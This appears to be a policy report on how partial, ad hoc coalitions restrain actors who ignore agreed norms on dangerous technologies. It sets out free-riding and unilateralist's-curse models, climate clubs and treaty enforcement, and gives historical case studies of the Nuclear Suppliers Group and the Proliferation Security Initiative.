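# Partial and ad hoc cooperation when some developers ignore agreed norms

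## Why one actor can defeat a norm, and what a partial agreement can change

Governments, companies and scientific bodies try to limit dangerous technologies by agreeing on norms, which are shared rules about what nobody should build, sell, release or use. Some norms are legally binding treaties, while others are professional codes, company promises or customs. Most are weak in the same way: when many actors are able to cause a harm, any one of them can do it alone, and the others' restraint does not undo the damage. An unconstrained actor is a state, firm or person that is able to build or use such a technology and does not follow the norms others have agreed, either because it broke a promise or because it never made one.

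A universal agreement would solve much of this, but states and firms rarely reach one in time. Those that want to act sooner have to settle for a partial arrangement, which is an agreement or practice that leaves out some of the actors able to cause the harm. Such arrangements are often also ad hoc, meaning that the participants create them for one problem, usually without a treaty or a permanent organisation. A group that goes ahead without waiting for universal agreement is called a coalition of the willing, and an actor that could cause the harm but has not joined is called an outsider.

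Small groups of this sort have become common in diplomacy, largely because they are quick. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?*, from January 2026, gives the example of I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, whose leaders held their first summit less than a year after it formed. The article also describes drawbacks. Members make voluntary commitments that nobody enforces, a change of leadership can derail the project, and many small coalitions may end up with conflicting rules. Dangerous technology adds another problem, because the actor who stays outside is often the one the others were worried about.

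### Four kinds of unconstrained actor

The term covers people in very different positions, and what anyone can do about them depends on which position they are in.

Some developers who ignore a norm had agreed to follow it, which gives the other parties a text to point to and a recognised right to complain. Russia, for example, threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals which destroy the ozone layer. The economist Barrett recounts in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the other parties threatened, more by implication than openly, to restrict trade with Russia, and that the threat worked.

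Other actors never agreed to the norm. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as its standard example. The United States was deeply involved in designing the treaty but did not ratify it. A state that does not ratify a treaty has not breached it. Members can give that state a reason to join or penalize it for staying out, but international law leaves the choice to the state.

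A third sort of actor knows the norm and sincerely thinks it wrong. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving policy to a security elite, and that ending it was worthwhile even if doing so helped more countries towards the bomb. The story comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Dissenters of this kind are not bargaining for better terms, so a trade penalty probably won't move them, though argument may.

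Finally, the law does not constrain some actors, either because no rule exists or because nobody with jurisdiction can enforce it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. Telling everyone to obey national law does not help, since the nation most in favour of the project is also the most likely to permit it.

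The kinds overlap. A scientist may sincerely disagree with a professional norm and also work in a country that has no statute on the matter. A coalition that misjudges which of these is the main reason the scientist ignores the norm will probably choose the wrong response.

### Who gets to apply the label

Calling somebody unconstrained assumes that the norm deserved obedience, and people dispute that. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues, who want people to defer to the group more often, raise his case as an objection to their own view. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. They reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better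 than their failures. They add that the relevant group might include more than the people who held the documents, and that many of those others would have voted for the leak.

That second reply depends on who votes. A vote among actors able to carry out a project over-represents enthusiasts, because those who judged it a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability. A vote among everyone affected avoids this, and could let millions overrule three. The three researchers think there is a case for excluding an actor who wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they do not settle the larger question of who should vote. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side and says that people bring up the idea especially when they want to stop somebody else.

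In practice, the label comes from whoever controls something the other party needs, such as a supplier, a port authority or a regulator of a large market, and not from an international court. This is a weakness of partial arrangements, because a coalition that can restrain a reckless outsider could use the same power against a competitor or a critic who is right.

### Why collective decisions are slow

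Legislatures have little time and many competing demands. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, the policy analyst Thierer describes the "pacing problem", the growing gap between what technology makes possible and what governments can keep up with. By the time members of the US Congress begin to understand one technology, a more pressing one has taken its place. Technology bills are a low priority for them and rarely pass, so Congress leaves hard questions to agencies, which are also overwhelmed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay about slow policy in June 2026. Meanwhile, companies keep making decisions, and Chatham House, the British institute for international affairs, observes that these often come before those of parliaments and ministries and carry more weight.

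Uncertainty about harm also delays legislation, and more staff and longer sessions would not fix that. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, governments could change its course cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms have invested, users depend on the technology, and changing course has become expensive. Legislators have no obvious good time to act in between.

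Agreements between states face more obstacles. Governments must negotiate a text, sign it, and then ratify it, which usually means going back to the same crowded legislatures. Kavanagh (2019), in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, adds that many of these technologies are dual-use (they have both peaceful and harmful uses) and that most countries increasingly treat them as central to national security. Governments also differ over values and guard their sovereignty. A UN expert group on cyber security, set up in 2016, ended without a report because its members could not agree about international law or their own future work.

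Talks on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, show how long these delays can last. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, took up the subject in 2013 but did not agree to start drafting rules until 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they were held back because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

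Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the states compromised on "elaborate", the conference president told reporters (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A group of governmental experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, after which the states will decide whether to make it binding. Even if the group keeps to schedule, it will finish the draft fifteen years after the subject was first opened, and a treaty would still need to be ratified. The Swiss government defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

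Russia's delegates in Geneva would have rejected the description of their country as an unconstrained actor. They argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that there was no gap to fill. Jurist reports that most of the other governments taking part replied that nobody had designed the laws of war for automated targeting. The 98 states could write a treaty by themselves, but the countries that have the technology could then stay out of it.

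### What slowness protects

The consensus rule that frustrated the majority in Geneva also prevents a majority from writing obligations for states that never consented to them, and small states have more reason than large ones to value that protection. Within a country, hearings, second chambers and judicial review do something similar by giving people who will bear the burden of a rule a chance to learn of it and object.

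Rules written in haste are also hard to undo. A rule written in a panic, while nobody understands the technology, may well stay in force for decades after the panic ends. A 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Thierer cites, found that American regulators had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

Fear of an unconstrained rival can also be mistaken. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

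A legislature can gain some speed without giving up consent by granting an official a standing power, which is legal authority to act later without new legislation. This lets the legislature debate the power calmly before the official needs to use it quickly. But the legislature still has to foresee the kind of harm involved, so a milder form of Collingridge's dilemma remains.

### Free riders and sincere mistakes

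Two quite different mechanisms lead an actor to defeat a norm that most others accept, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Nordhaus defines free riding as receiving the benefits of a public good without contributing to the costs. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from a ton of emissions multiplied by its share of world output. Ten countries of equal size would therefore each choose a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average is about 12%. Total emission cuts are far too small, even though every country in the model correctly follows its own interest.

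The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no agent is selfish. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that several agents each want to act only if acting would be good for the world. Each estimates the value of the act, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Agents who judge the act harmful do nothing, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts. If each agent independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

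If an act's true value is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a single agent will wrongly judge the act worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Each agent is as careful as before, but a larger group has more chances for an honest error.

The three researchers propose that well-meaning agents correct for this. They can pool what they know, or demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of the model, an agent who knows that three others could also act should do so only if the estimated value exceeds 1, whereas a lone agent would act on anything above zero. Agents can also keep their own opinion but defer to the group when they act, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when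 they suspended research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California could agree on guidelines the following February. The pause held, but it relied on scientists who recognised one another's good faith. The proposed remedy is likewise meant for people who already care about the common good, and it would not restrain a free rider.

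The curse also applies in reverse when any member can block a decision, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome. In the same model, if 128 parties each had a veto, a measure with a true value of +1 would almost never pass. This suggests that a consensus rule among so many parties would stop good measures even if every delegation were sincere. The model doesn't forecast outcomes in Geneva, however, since diplomats talk to one another and often block measures out of interest rather than error.

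### What eight out of ten can achieve

To see what a partial agreement can do, suppose that ten actors could each cause some harm, and that each has a 5% chance of causing it over a given period, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Now suppose eight of the ten fully commit to the norm and comply. Only two can still cause the harm, so the risk falls to 1 − 0.95², about 10%. The agreement greatly reduces the risk even though a fifth of the capable actors ignore it. It also reduces the risk more than a weak agreement that all ten sign but that only halves each one's risk, which would leave the total at 22%.

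Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to outsiders or to places without the restriction, can undermine the agreement. Customers, researchers and money that the eight turn away may go to the remaining two. If this raises each outsider's chance of causing the harm to 20%, the total risk becomes 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and eight actors have given up a technology to reduce the risk by four percentage points. At about 23% each, the reduction disappears, and above that the agreement increases the total risk.

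It also matters whether the ten risks are independent. If a single event, such as a leaked recipe, would trigger all ten at once, the total risk is closer to 5% even before any agreement, and binding eight of the developers barely reduces it.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Within a country, a court could compel holdouts to join an agreement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can do this between states. An agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member is better off staying than leaving, given how the others would respond. Barrett used two models, one of who signs, on what terms, and how non-signatories behave, and another in which countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation at all when many countries share the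 resource.

Treaties are hard to enforce because carrying out a threatened punishment usually hurts the countries that impose it. A larger breach needs a larger punishment, which is a less credible threat. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the greatest gains. He also separates participation from compliance. A state that can lawfully leave a treaty has no need to cheat on it, so negotiators should first ask how to keep states in. Leaving is the larger temptation, so if the members can deter that, they can deter smaller breaches without extra measures.

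Full participation does not show that a treaty has overcome free riding, because states may all have joined only because it requires little of them. For climate change, Barrett still prefers a broad, shallow treaty to a narrow, deep one, since the total cost of cutting emissions falls as more countries take part. But when a single lapse is enough to cause the damage, as in the ten-actor example, deep commitments from a few actors can be worth more than token promises from all, provided that leakage stays small.

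The Montreal Protocol escaped the trap by forbidding trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. The threat was credible because members feared leakage, the movement of production to non-members, so cutting off that trade served their own interest. Barrett adds that sanctions must also be fair. They are acceptable against a free rider, who wants the benefit and leaves the cost to others, but may not be against a country that has no interest in the benefit. Members paid the compliance costs of developing countries, which helped make the threat fair as well as credible.

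### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus generalised the idea using the economic concept of a club, a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something they all benefit from. A club works if there is a benefit to share, each member gains from joining, members can exclude or penalise outsiders without losing much themselves, and nobody wants to leave. Climate treaties do not meet the last two conditions. In his simple model, where countries are identical and outsiders face no penalty, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Each new member increases what every member must do, and so increases the temptation to quit.

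Members of his proposed Climate Club would keep a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At $50, it took about 5%. At $100, the club largely failed, even with tariffs close to 10%, the highest he tried.

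If the other high-income countries had already joined at $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining them if there were no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, partly by avoiding the tariff itself and partly by collecting it from countries still outside, so this penalty, unlike most, benefits those who impose it.

The coalition succeeded with a target carbon price of $25 but failed at $100, because the cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of exclusion from trade does not change. At some point, countries prefer to pay the penalty. At mid-range tariffs, the average carbon price in the model was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, so an overly demanding target can reduce what a coalition achieves.

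The result relies heavily on the assumptions that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to allow the tariffs. Nordhaus presents his figures as an extended example and warns about the danger to the trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack both credibility and legitimacy. The kind of harm also differs, because every ton of carbon dioxide avoided helps a little, whereas even one engineered pathogen may be too many. A tariff that persuades 14 regions out of 15 would still leave the most reluctant region in possession of one.

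Shutting an outsider out of a market deters it from breaking a norm only if it would lose more than it gains. Suppose that an outsider gains 6 by breaking the norm and sells into a market worth 40 to it, in the same unit. If a coalition controls a share *s* of that market and shuts the outsider out, the outsider loses 40*s*. Exclusion deters only if 40*s* is greater than 6, so the coalition must control more than 15% of the market.

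That figure is encouragingly low, but it rises quickly. If the outsider can resell half of the lost goods elsewhere, the coalition needs more than 30%. If the outsider also believes there is only a 50% chance that the coalition will carry out its threat, the figure rises to 60%. If breaking the norm is worth more than 40, no share is enough.

Coalitions can improve these odds through conditional access and control of chokepoints. Conditional access means letting an actor use a market, supply or service only if it meets the group's rules. The outsider can choose at any time whether to comply, and the group need not organise a new punishment for each violation. A chokepoint is an input or route that outsiders need and few suppliers control. A small group that holds one can impose a loss disproportionate to its market share, at least until the outsider finds a substitute. Neither method does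 much to restrain a person who wants no access and sells nothing.

### Five questions for each case

The evidence on how these mechanisms work in practice comes from nine cases: three from arms control, two from biotechnology and four from AI. The same five questions apply to each.

1. Who could cause the harm, and who stayed outside? The ten-actor example depends on this count, and a coalition's list of members tells only half of it.
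2. How long did action take? The time runs from when somebody able to act knew of the danger, which may be years before the first meeting.
3. What lever reached outsiders? It might be a tariff, a chokepoint, a standing power or nothing more than reputation, and it has to suit the kind of actor.
4. What did outsiders do next? They may comply, retaliate, find another supplier or take over the business that members gave up.
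5. Who authorised and reviewed the action? A coalition that moves faster than a legislature has usually gone around somebody's right to object, and it matters whether anyone could later tell it to stop.

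## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: exporters agree to withhold technology

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which its government called a peaceful test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian work and that used heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The reactor also had no safeguards, the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. One reason is that Canada agreed to supply the reactor before the agency existed (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*, 2025).

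Within a year, seven exporting states were meeting privately in London to agree on what they would refuse to sell and what conditions they would place on the rest. They were the United States, its allies Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany, and also France and the Soviet Union. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a coalition of the willing that tried to use its members' hold on nuclear supplies as a chokepoint.

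### Why the exporters went around the treaty

Article III.2 of the NPT already barred members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material would be under safeguards. The treaty does not define such equipment, so fifteen suppliers began meeting as a committee in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to write a list. It became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards, according to the committee's own history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026).

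The Zangger Committee could not do what the Americans wanted after the Indian test. Article III.2 covers material and equipment but not technology, meaning the designs and know-how for building a plant. The committee's link to the treaty also kept out France, a major exporter that had refused to sign. In March 1974, two months before the test, an American interagency committee had warned that other suppliers might ignore the trigger list if they thought France would sell the same goods without safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows how much of the later diplomacy was an attempt to stop this leakage.

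Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, which would be easier to manage than a large public conference. France had a strong bargaining position because West Germany would attend only if the other key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France. French officials feared that they would be isolated at the meeting, or that poorer countries would accuse them of joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But France also had reasons to attend. American advisers believed that it wanted to remain the only nuclear-armed state in Western Europe (presumably meaning the continent, since Britain had the bomb), and the French civil nuclear programme depended on enriched uranium from the United States.

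On 18 April 1975 Kissinger assured the French ambassador, as Paris had asked, that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The seven met five days later. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reports general agreement that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives with what they bought.

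The seven suppliers could not agree how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspection. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, not only the imported ones. France objected that this would in effect impose the NPT on states that, like France, had rejected it. British officials explored a compromise they called "contamination", in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards, but no compromise won general support. The guidelines they settled on in November 1975 left out full-scope safeguards.

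The group agreed on common rules within eighteen months of the explosion, which is very quick compared with the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. It moved quickly because it kept its membership small and settled for what its most reluctant member would accept. A French official predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator", and his American counterpart agreed that such exercises usually ended that way.

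### How the controls work

The group has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Its members adopt the same guidelines, and each government puts them into its own export law. The IAEA publishes the guidelines as INFCIRC/254 but does not enforce them. Part 1 covers items made specially for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods such as machine tools.

Suppose that an engineering firm in a member state receives a foreign order for high-frequency inverters, which are electrical devices that can run industrial motors or the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The firm must ask its own government for a licence. The dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), list what officials should consider:

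- whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and has all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards
- whether the equipment suits the stated purpose, and whether that purpose suits the buyer
- whether the buyer has a record of secret or illegal purchases
- whether the goods might be resold to somebody more dangerous

Before approving the sale, officials should obtain a statement from the buyer of where and how it will use the inverters, and a promise not to use them for nuclear explosives or in uninspected nuclear plants. Since 2004, a "catch-all" rule has also let governments block exports of unlisted goods that may be intended for a weapons programme.

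If the government refuses the licence, it notifies the other members. None of them should then approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused. That government can't veto the sale, so another member can still approve it after consulting. But the notice means members can't claim they didn't know about the refusal, and governments have much less reason to fear that if they refuse, a competitor will simply get the order.

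Suppose five suppliers each have a 20% chance of misjudging a dangerous order as harmless. A buyer who can approach all five in turn, with none of them aware of the earlier refusals, will succeed about 67% of the time. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and refusal notices help counter it by pooling information. If the five suppliers shared everything they knew and made a single joint judgment, the buyer's chance would fall to 20%, even if that judgment were no better than any one supplier's.

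The rules for specially designed nuclear items are stricter. The buyer's government must give assurances about peaceful use, protect the material physically, and ask permission before passing on the most sensitive items. Since 1992 it has also needed full-scope safeguards, unless it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* allow an exception only when a transfer is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility.

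### Fourteen years without a meeting

These controls took much longer to build than the 1975 agreement suggests. After meeting in September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart, who worked from British government files, attributes the gap mainly to France, which still rejected full-scope safeguards and doubted that further meetings were worth the anger they would cause in developing countries. The Carter administration had also turned its attention to reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and had started a separate international study of it.

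Pakistan was meanwhile buying parts for uranium centrifuges. It mostly avoided items on the trigger list and ordered dual-use goods from European suppliers through contacts of the engineer A. Q. Khan. The British government knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters. The group was not meeting, so Britain controlled its own exports and approached other countries one at a time. It began with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which it believed made inverters, and then approached six more countries that might be able to make them. Some governments agreed to control dual-use goods, but they acted slowly and their rules differed.

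Stewart argues that the lapse did real harm, and that a working group would probably have coordinated these controls. It is hard to say how much the group would have achieved, because Pakistan had functioning centrifuges by 1978, about two years after the first British warning. Even if the group had met regularly, its members would have had to agree on a list by consensus, pass it into national law and brief customs officers within that time.

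The group revived only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. A working group drew up a dual-use list in four meetings over nine months. In April 1992, in Warsaw, the members adopted the list, the system of refusal notices and, at last, full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. France had by then decided to join the NPT, which removed the old objection. The complete arrangement came about eighteen years after the Americans circulated their first proposals in 1974.

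### Whether withholding technology slowed anyone

The most visible early successes were two cancelled sales. France had contracted to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which could have given either country a way to obtain plutonium for weapons. South Korea gave up its order in early 1976 under American pressure. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the other plant.

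It is hard to say how much credit the group deserves for this. Kissinger had promised that its decisions would not apply to existing contracts, so the United States addressed both sales in private talks with the governments concerned. But a 1977 British paper, summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 9-11 from FCO 66910* (2023), credited the group with bringing France into line on non-proliferation. France's promise of "restraint" in the guidelines may well have made American demands easier to accept. The French records that might settle the matter are closed indefinitely.

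Pakistan lost the reprocessing plant and got its bomb material from centrifuges instead. The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks such episodes reveal a basic weakness in export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states can build the simple gas centrifuge developed in the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies.

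According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, Kemp found that fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges using minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now muster. Kemp argues that limited access to technology once held states back but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, because states' industrial skills grew while the machines needed for a bomb stayed the same. If so, the suppliers were building their controls around a chokepoint that was already failing. Kemp adds that centrifuge plants are very hard to detect, and concludes that governments may need to return to institutions that address why states want nuclear weapons.

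In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, calls the article well researched and highly intelligent. But he points out that the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945, and he doubts that one article will end the argument.

American officials had conceded part of Kemp's point from the beginning. George Vest, who negotiated the 1975 guidelines for the United States, reported to Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing the technology itself.

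Controls may still be useful against a state that could build the technology itself, because it may still prefer to buy it. Pakistan and Iraq both went to great trouble to buy abroad, which suggests that imports saved them time or reduced the risk of failure. Foreign orders also make a programme easier to detect. British officials realised that Pakistan was enriching uranium because they noticed what it was trying to buy. However, a state that cannot import parts may learn to make them, and its programme will then be harder to detect.

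Kemp's evidence is also limited to centrifuges, so it does not show that a reprocessing plant is equally easy to build. Neither he nor Stewart measures how long the controls delayed any particular programme. The controls probably can delay a state that needs foreign parts but do little against one that has the skill and patience to work alone.

### An exception for India

The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its military facilities to inspectors. Members did not always observe the rule strictly. Russia's dealings with India over enriched uranium and a power plant in 1994 led to complaints that Russia was not keeping its commitments. In May 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, and the members met that October to reaffirm the guidelines.

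Ten years later, in September 2008, the members exempted India, agreeing that they could sell it both trigger-list and dual-use items for use in safeguarded civilian facilities. The United States had announced a plan for civil nuclear cooperation with India in July 2005 and needed the group's consent. According to the group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), India in return separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, accepted safeguards on the civilian ones, tightened its export controls, and promised to follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on testing.

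This conditional access brought an outsider closer to the norm, and India now applies export rules that it had no part in writing. But the group asked much less of India than of everybody else, since India kept its weapons and its uninspected military plants. The terms of the deal, in Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), provide for consultations if any member thinks circumstances require them, but set no automatic penalty for another nuclear test.

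The members also wrote the exception for India alone, when they could have set conditions that any state outside the NPT might meet. Pakistan received no similar offer. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in Pakistan's The News International, calls the waiver a wrong precedent and warns that excluded states may feel driven to get around the system. Pakistan has an obvious national interest in that argument, but the National Security Archive, an American research institute, also describes the exception as one that "haunts the nonproliferation regime". The group failed to apply its main rule to a favoured outsider. India's nuclear test had caused the group to form, but by 2008 India's friends in the group valued its trade and partnership more than the rule.

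The exemption permitted sales without requiring them, and some exporters remained cautious. Australia did not agree to sell uranium to India until July 2026, as Dutta reports in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (2026).

### What the consensus rule does now

The group has grown from seven governments to 48, including China, Russia and the United States. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, are not members.

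India applied to join in 2016 and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, says that most members support India, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, but that decisions need consensus. China has been the best-known opponent. After the annual meeting in Seoul in June 2016, the members announced only that they would keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). Ten years later India was still collecting expressions of support, including one in June 2026 reported in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

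The written entry terms do not settle the dispute. Members are to consider whether an applicant can supply listed items, follows the guidelines, has working export laws, supports non-proliferation, and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. The IAEA's circular describes these as factors to consider, so the members could admit India if they all agreed. France was outside the treaty when it helped found the group. Unlike the 2008 exemption, admission would give India a veto, which it could use to keep Pakistan out.

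The group has continued to update its control lists under the consensus rule. Members agreed 54 changes after a three-year review that ended in 2013. At their 2025 meeting, they adjusted the entry for turboexpanders, a type of industrial cooling machine, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) notes that the IAEA published the latest full lists in April 2026. Governments can agree on a machine's temperature range because little else depends on it. They deadlock over membership, where each of the 48 governments can protect an ally or block a rival without giving anything up.

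### The charge of a cartel

French diplomats predicted in 1975 that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel designed to hold them back, and many did. Newspaper leaks made the secret meetings look worse. The members published their guidelines in 1978 partly to answer this complaint.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Stewart found that in 1975 Britain wanted, among other things, guidelines that would not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state. The rules of that decade applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. French officials said they wanted common rules so that suppliers would not undercut one another for commercial advantage. That is a reasonable way to prevent leakage, but members of a cartel might justify common rules in the same way.

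In the group's 2026 account, the members acknowledge that outsiders have had to meet requirements they did not help to write. They reply that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no joint decisions on licences. Most members are large importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as other importers. They also say that few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If that is right, the group does not behave much like a commercial cartel, which would restrict sales to good customers too. Outsiders have to take the claims about refusals largely on trust because the group's discussions are confidential.

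The wider NPT membership has given some consent to the group's main rule, which makes full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference recommended the rule two years before the group adopted it, and the 1995 conference endorsed it. But a buyer who believes a particular refusal was unfair can still complain only to the government that refused, under that government's law, because each government licenses its own exports.

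## The Proliferation Security Initiative: stopping shipments without a treaty

On 10 December 2002, a Spanish warship acting on a tip from American intelligence stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean cargo to Yemen, in the Indian Ocean. Inspectors found fifteen Scud missiles among 40,000 bags of cement in the hold, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative*. Spain had no legal authority to take the missiles, so the ship sailed on with them aboard.

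The law of the sea treats boarding a ship and taking its cargo as separate matters. On the high seas, which belong to no state, a ship normally answers only to its flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. Warships may also board a vessel that appears to have no nationality. The *So San* was flying no flag, and North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name, so Spain could send inspectors aboard. (The ship had a Cambodian registration, according to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a chronology from an American non-profit organisation.)

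No law prohibited the sale, so there was no legal basis for seizing the missiles. Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that limit missile exports. Yemen said the missiles were its property and reportedly promised Washington that it would not pass them on or buy more. Guidelines like those of the nuclear suppliers restrain only exporters who accept them, so they could not have stopped North Korea.

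### What the eleven founders agreed

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the *So San* affair. Ten states joined the United States at the start: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. By September they had agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. Interdiction here means stopping and searching a suspect shipment, and seizing the cargo if the law allows.

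The statement is a political commitment and has no legal force. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and related materials. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), participants review their laws and strengthen them where necessary, resolve to act against suspect shipments, and agree to "seriously consider" letting other states board ships that fly their flag.

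American officials liked to call the initiative "an activity, not an organization". It has no secretariat or budget of its own. Experts from 21 participating states plan its exercises, and each government pays for what it does.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a shipment of centrifuge parts is on its way. If the parts are on a container ship due to stop in a participant's port, customs officers can search the ship under their own law and seize the parts if the cargo breaks that law. If the ship stays at sea, officials can ask its owner to divert it, or ask the flag state for permission to board. If the parts are travelling by air, a participant can refuse to let the plane cross its airspace, or ground it when it lands to refuel. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "broken tail-light scenario", after a police officer who suspects a driver of something serious and pulls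 him over for a faulty lamp.

Much of this depends on navies, customs services and lawyers in different countries working together at short notice, so the participants spend a lot of time on exercises. In one exercise in Singapore in October 2009, about 2,000 people from 19 participating countries practised boarding a merchant ship and diverting it to port, where civilian agencies searched it.

### Permission from the flag state

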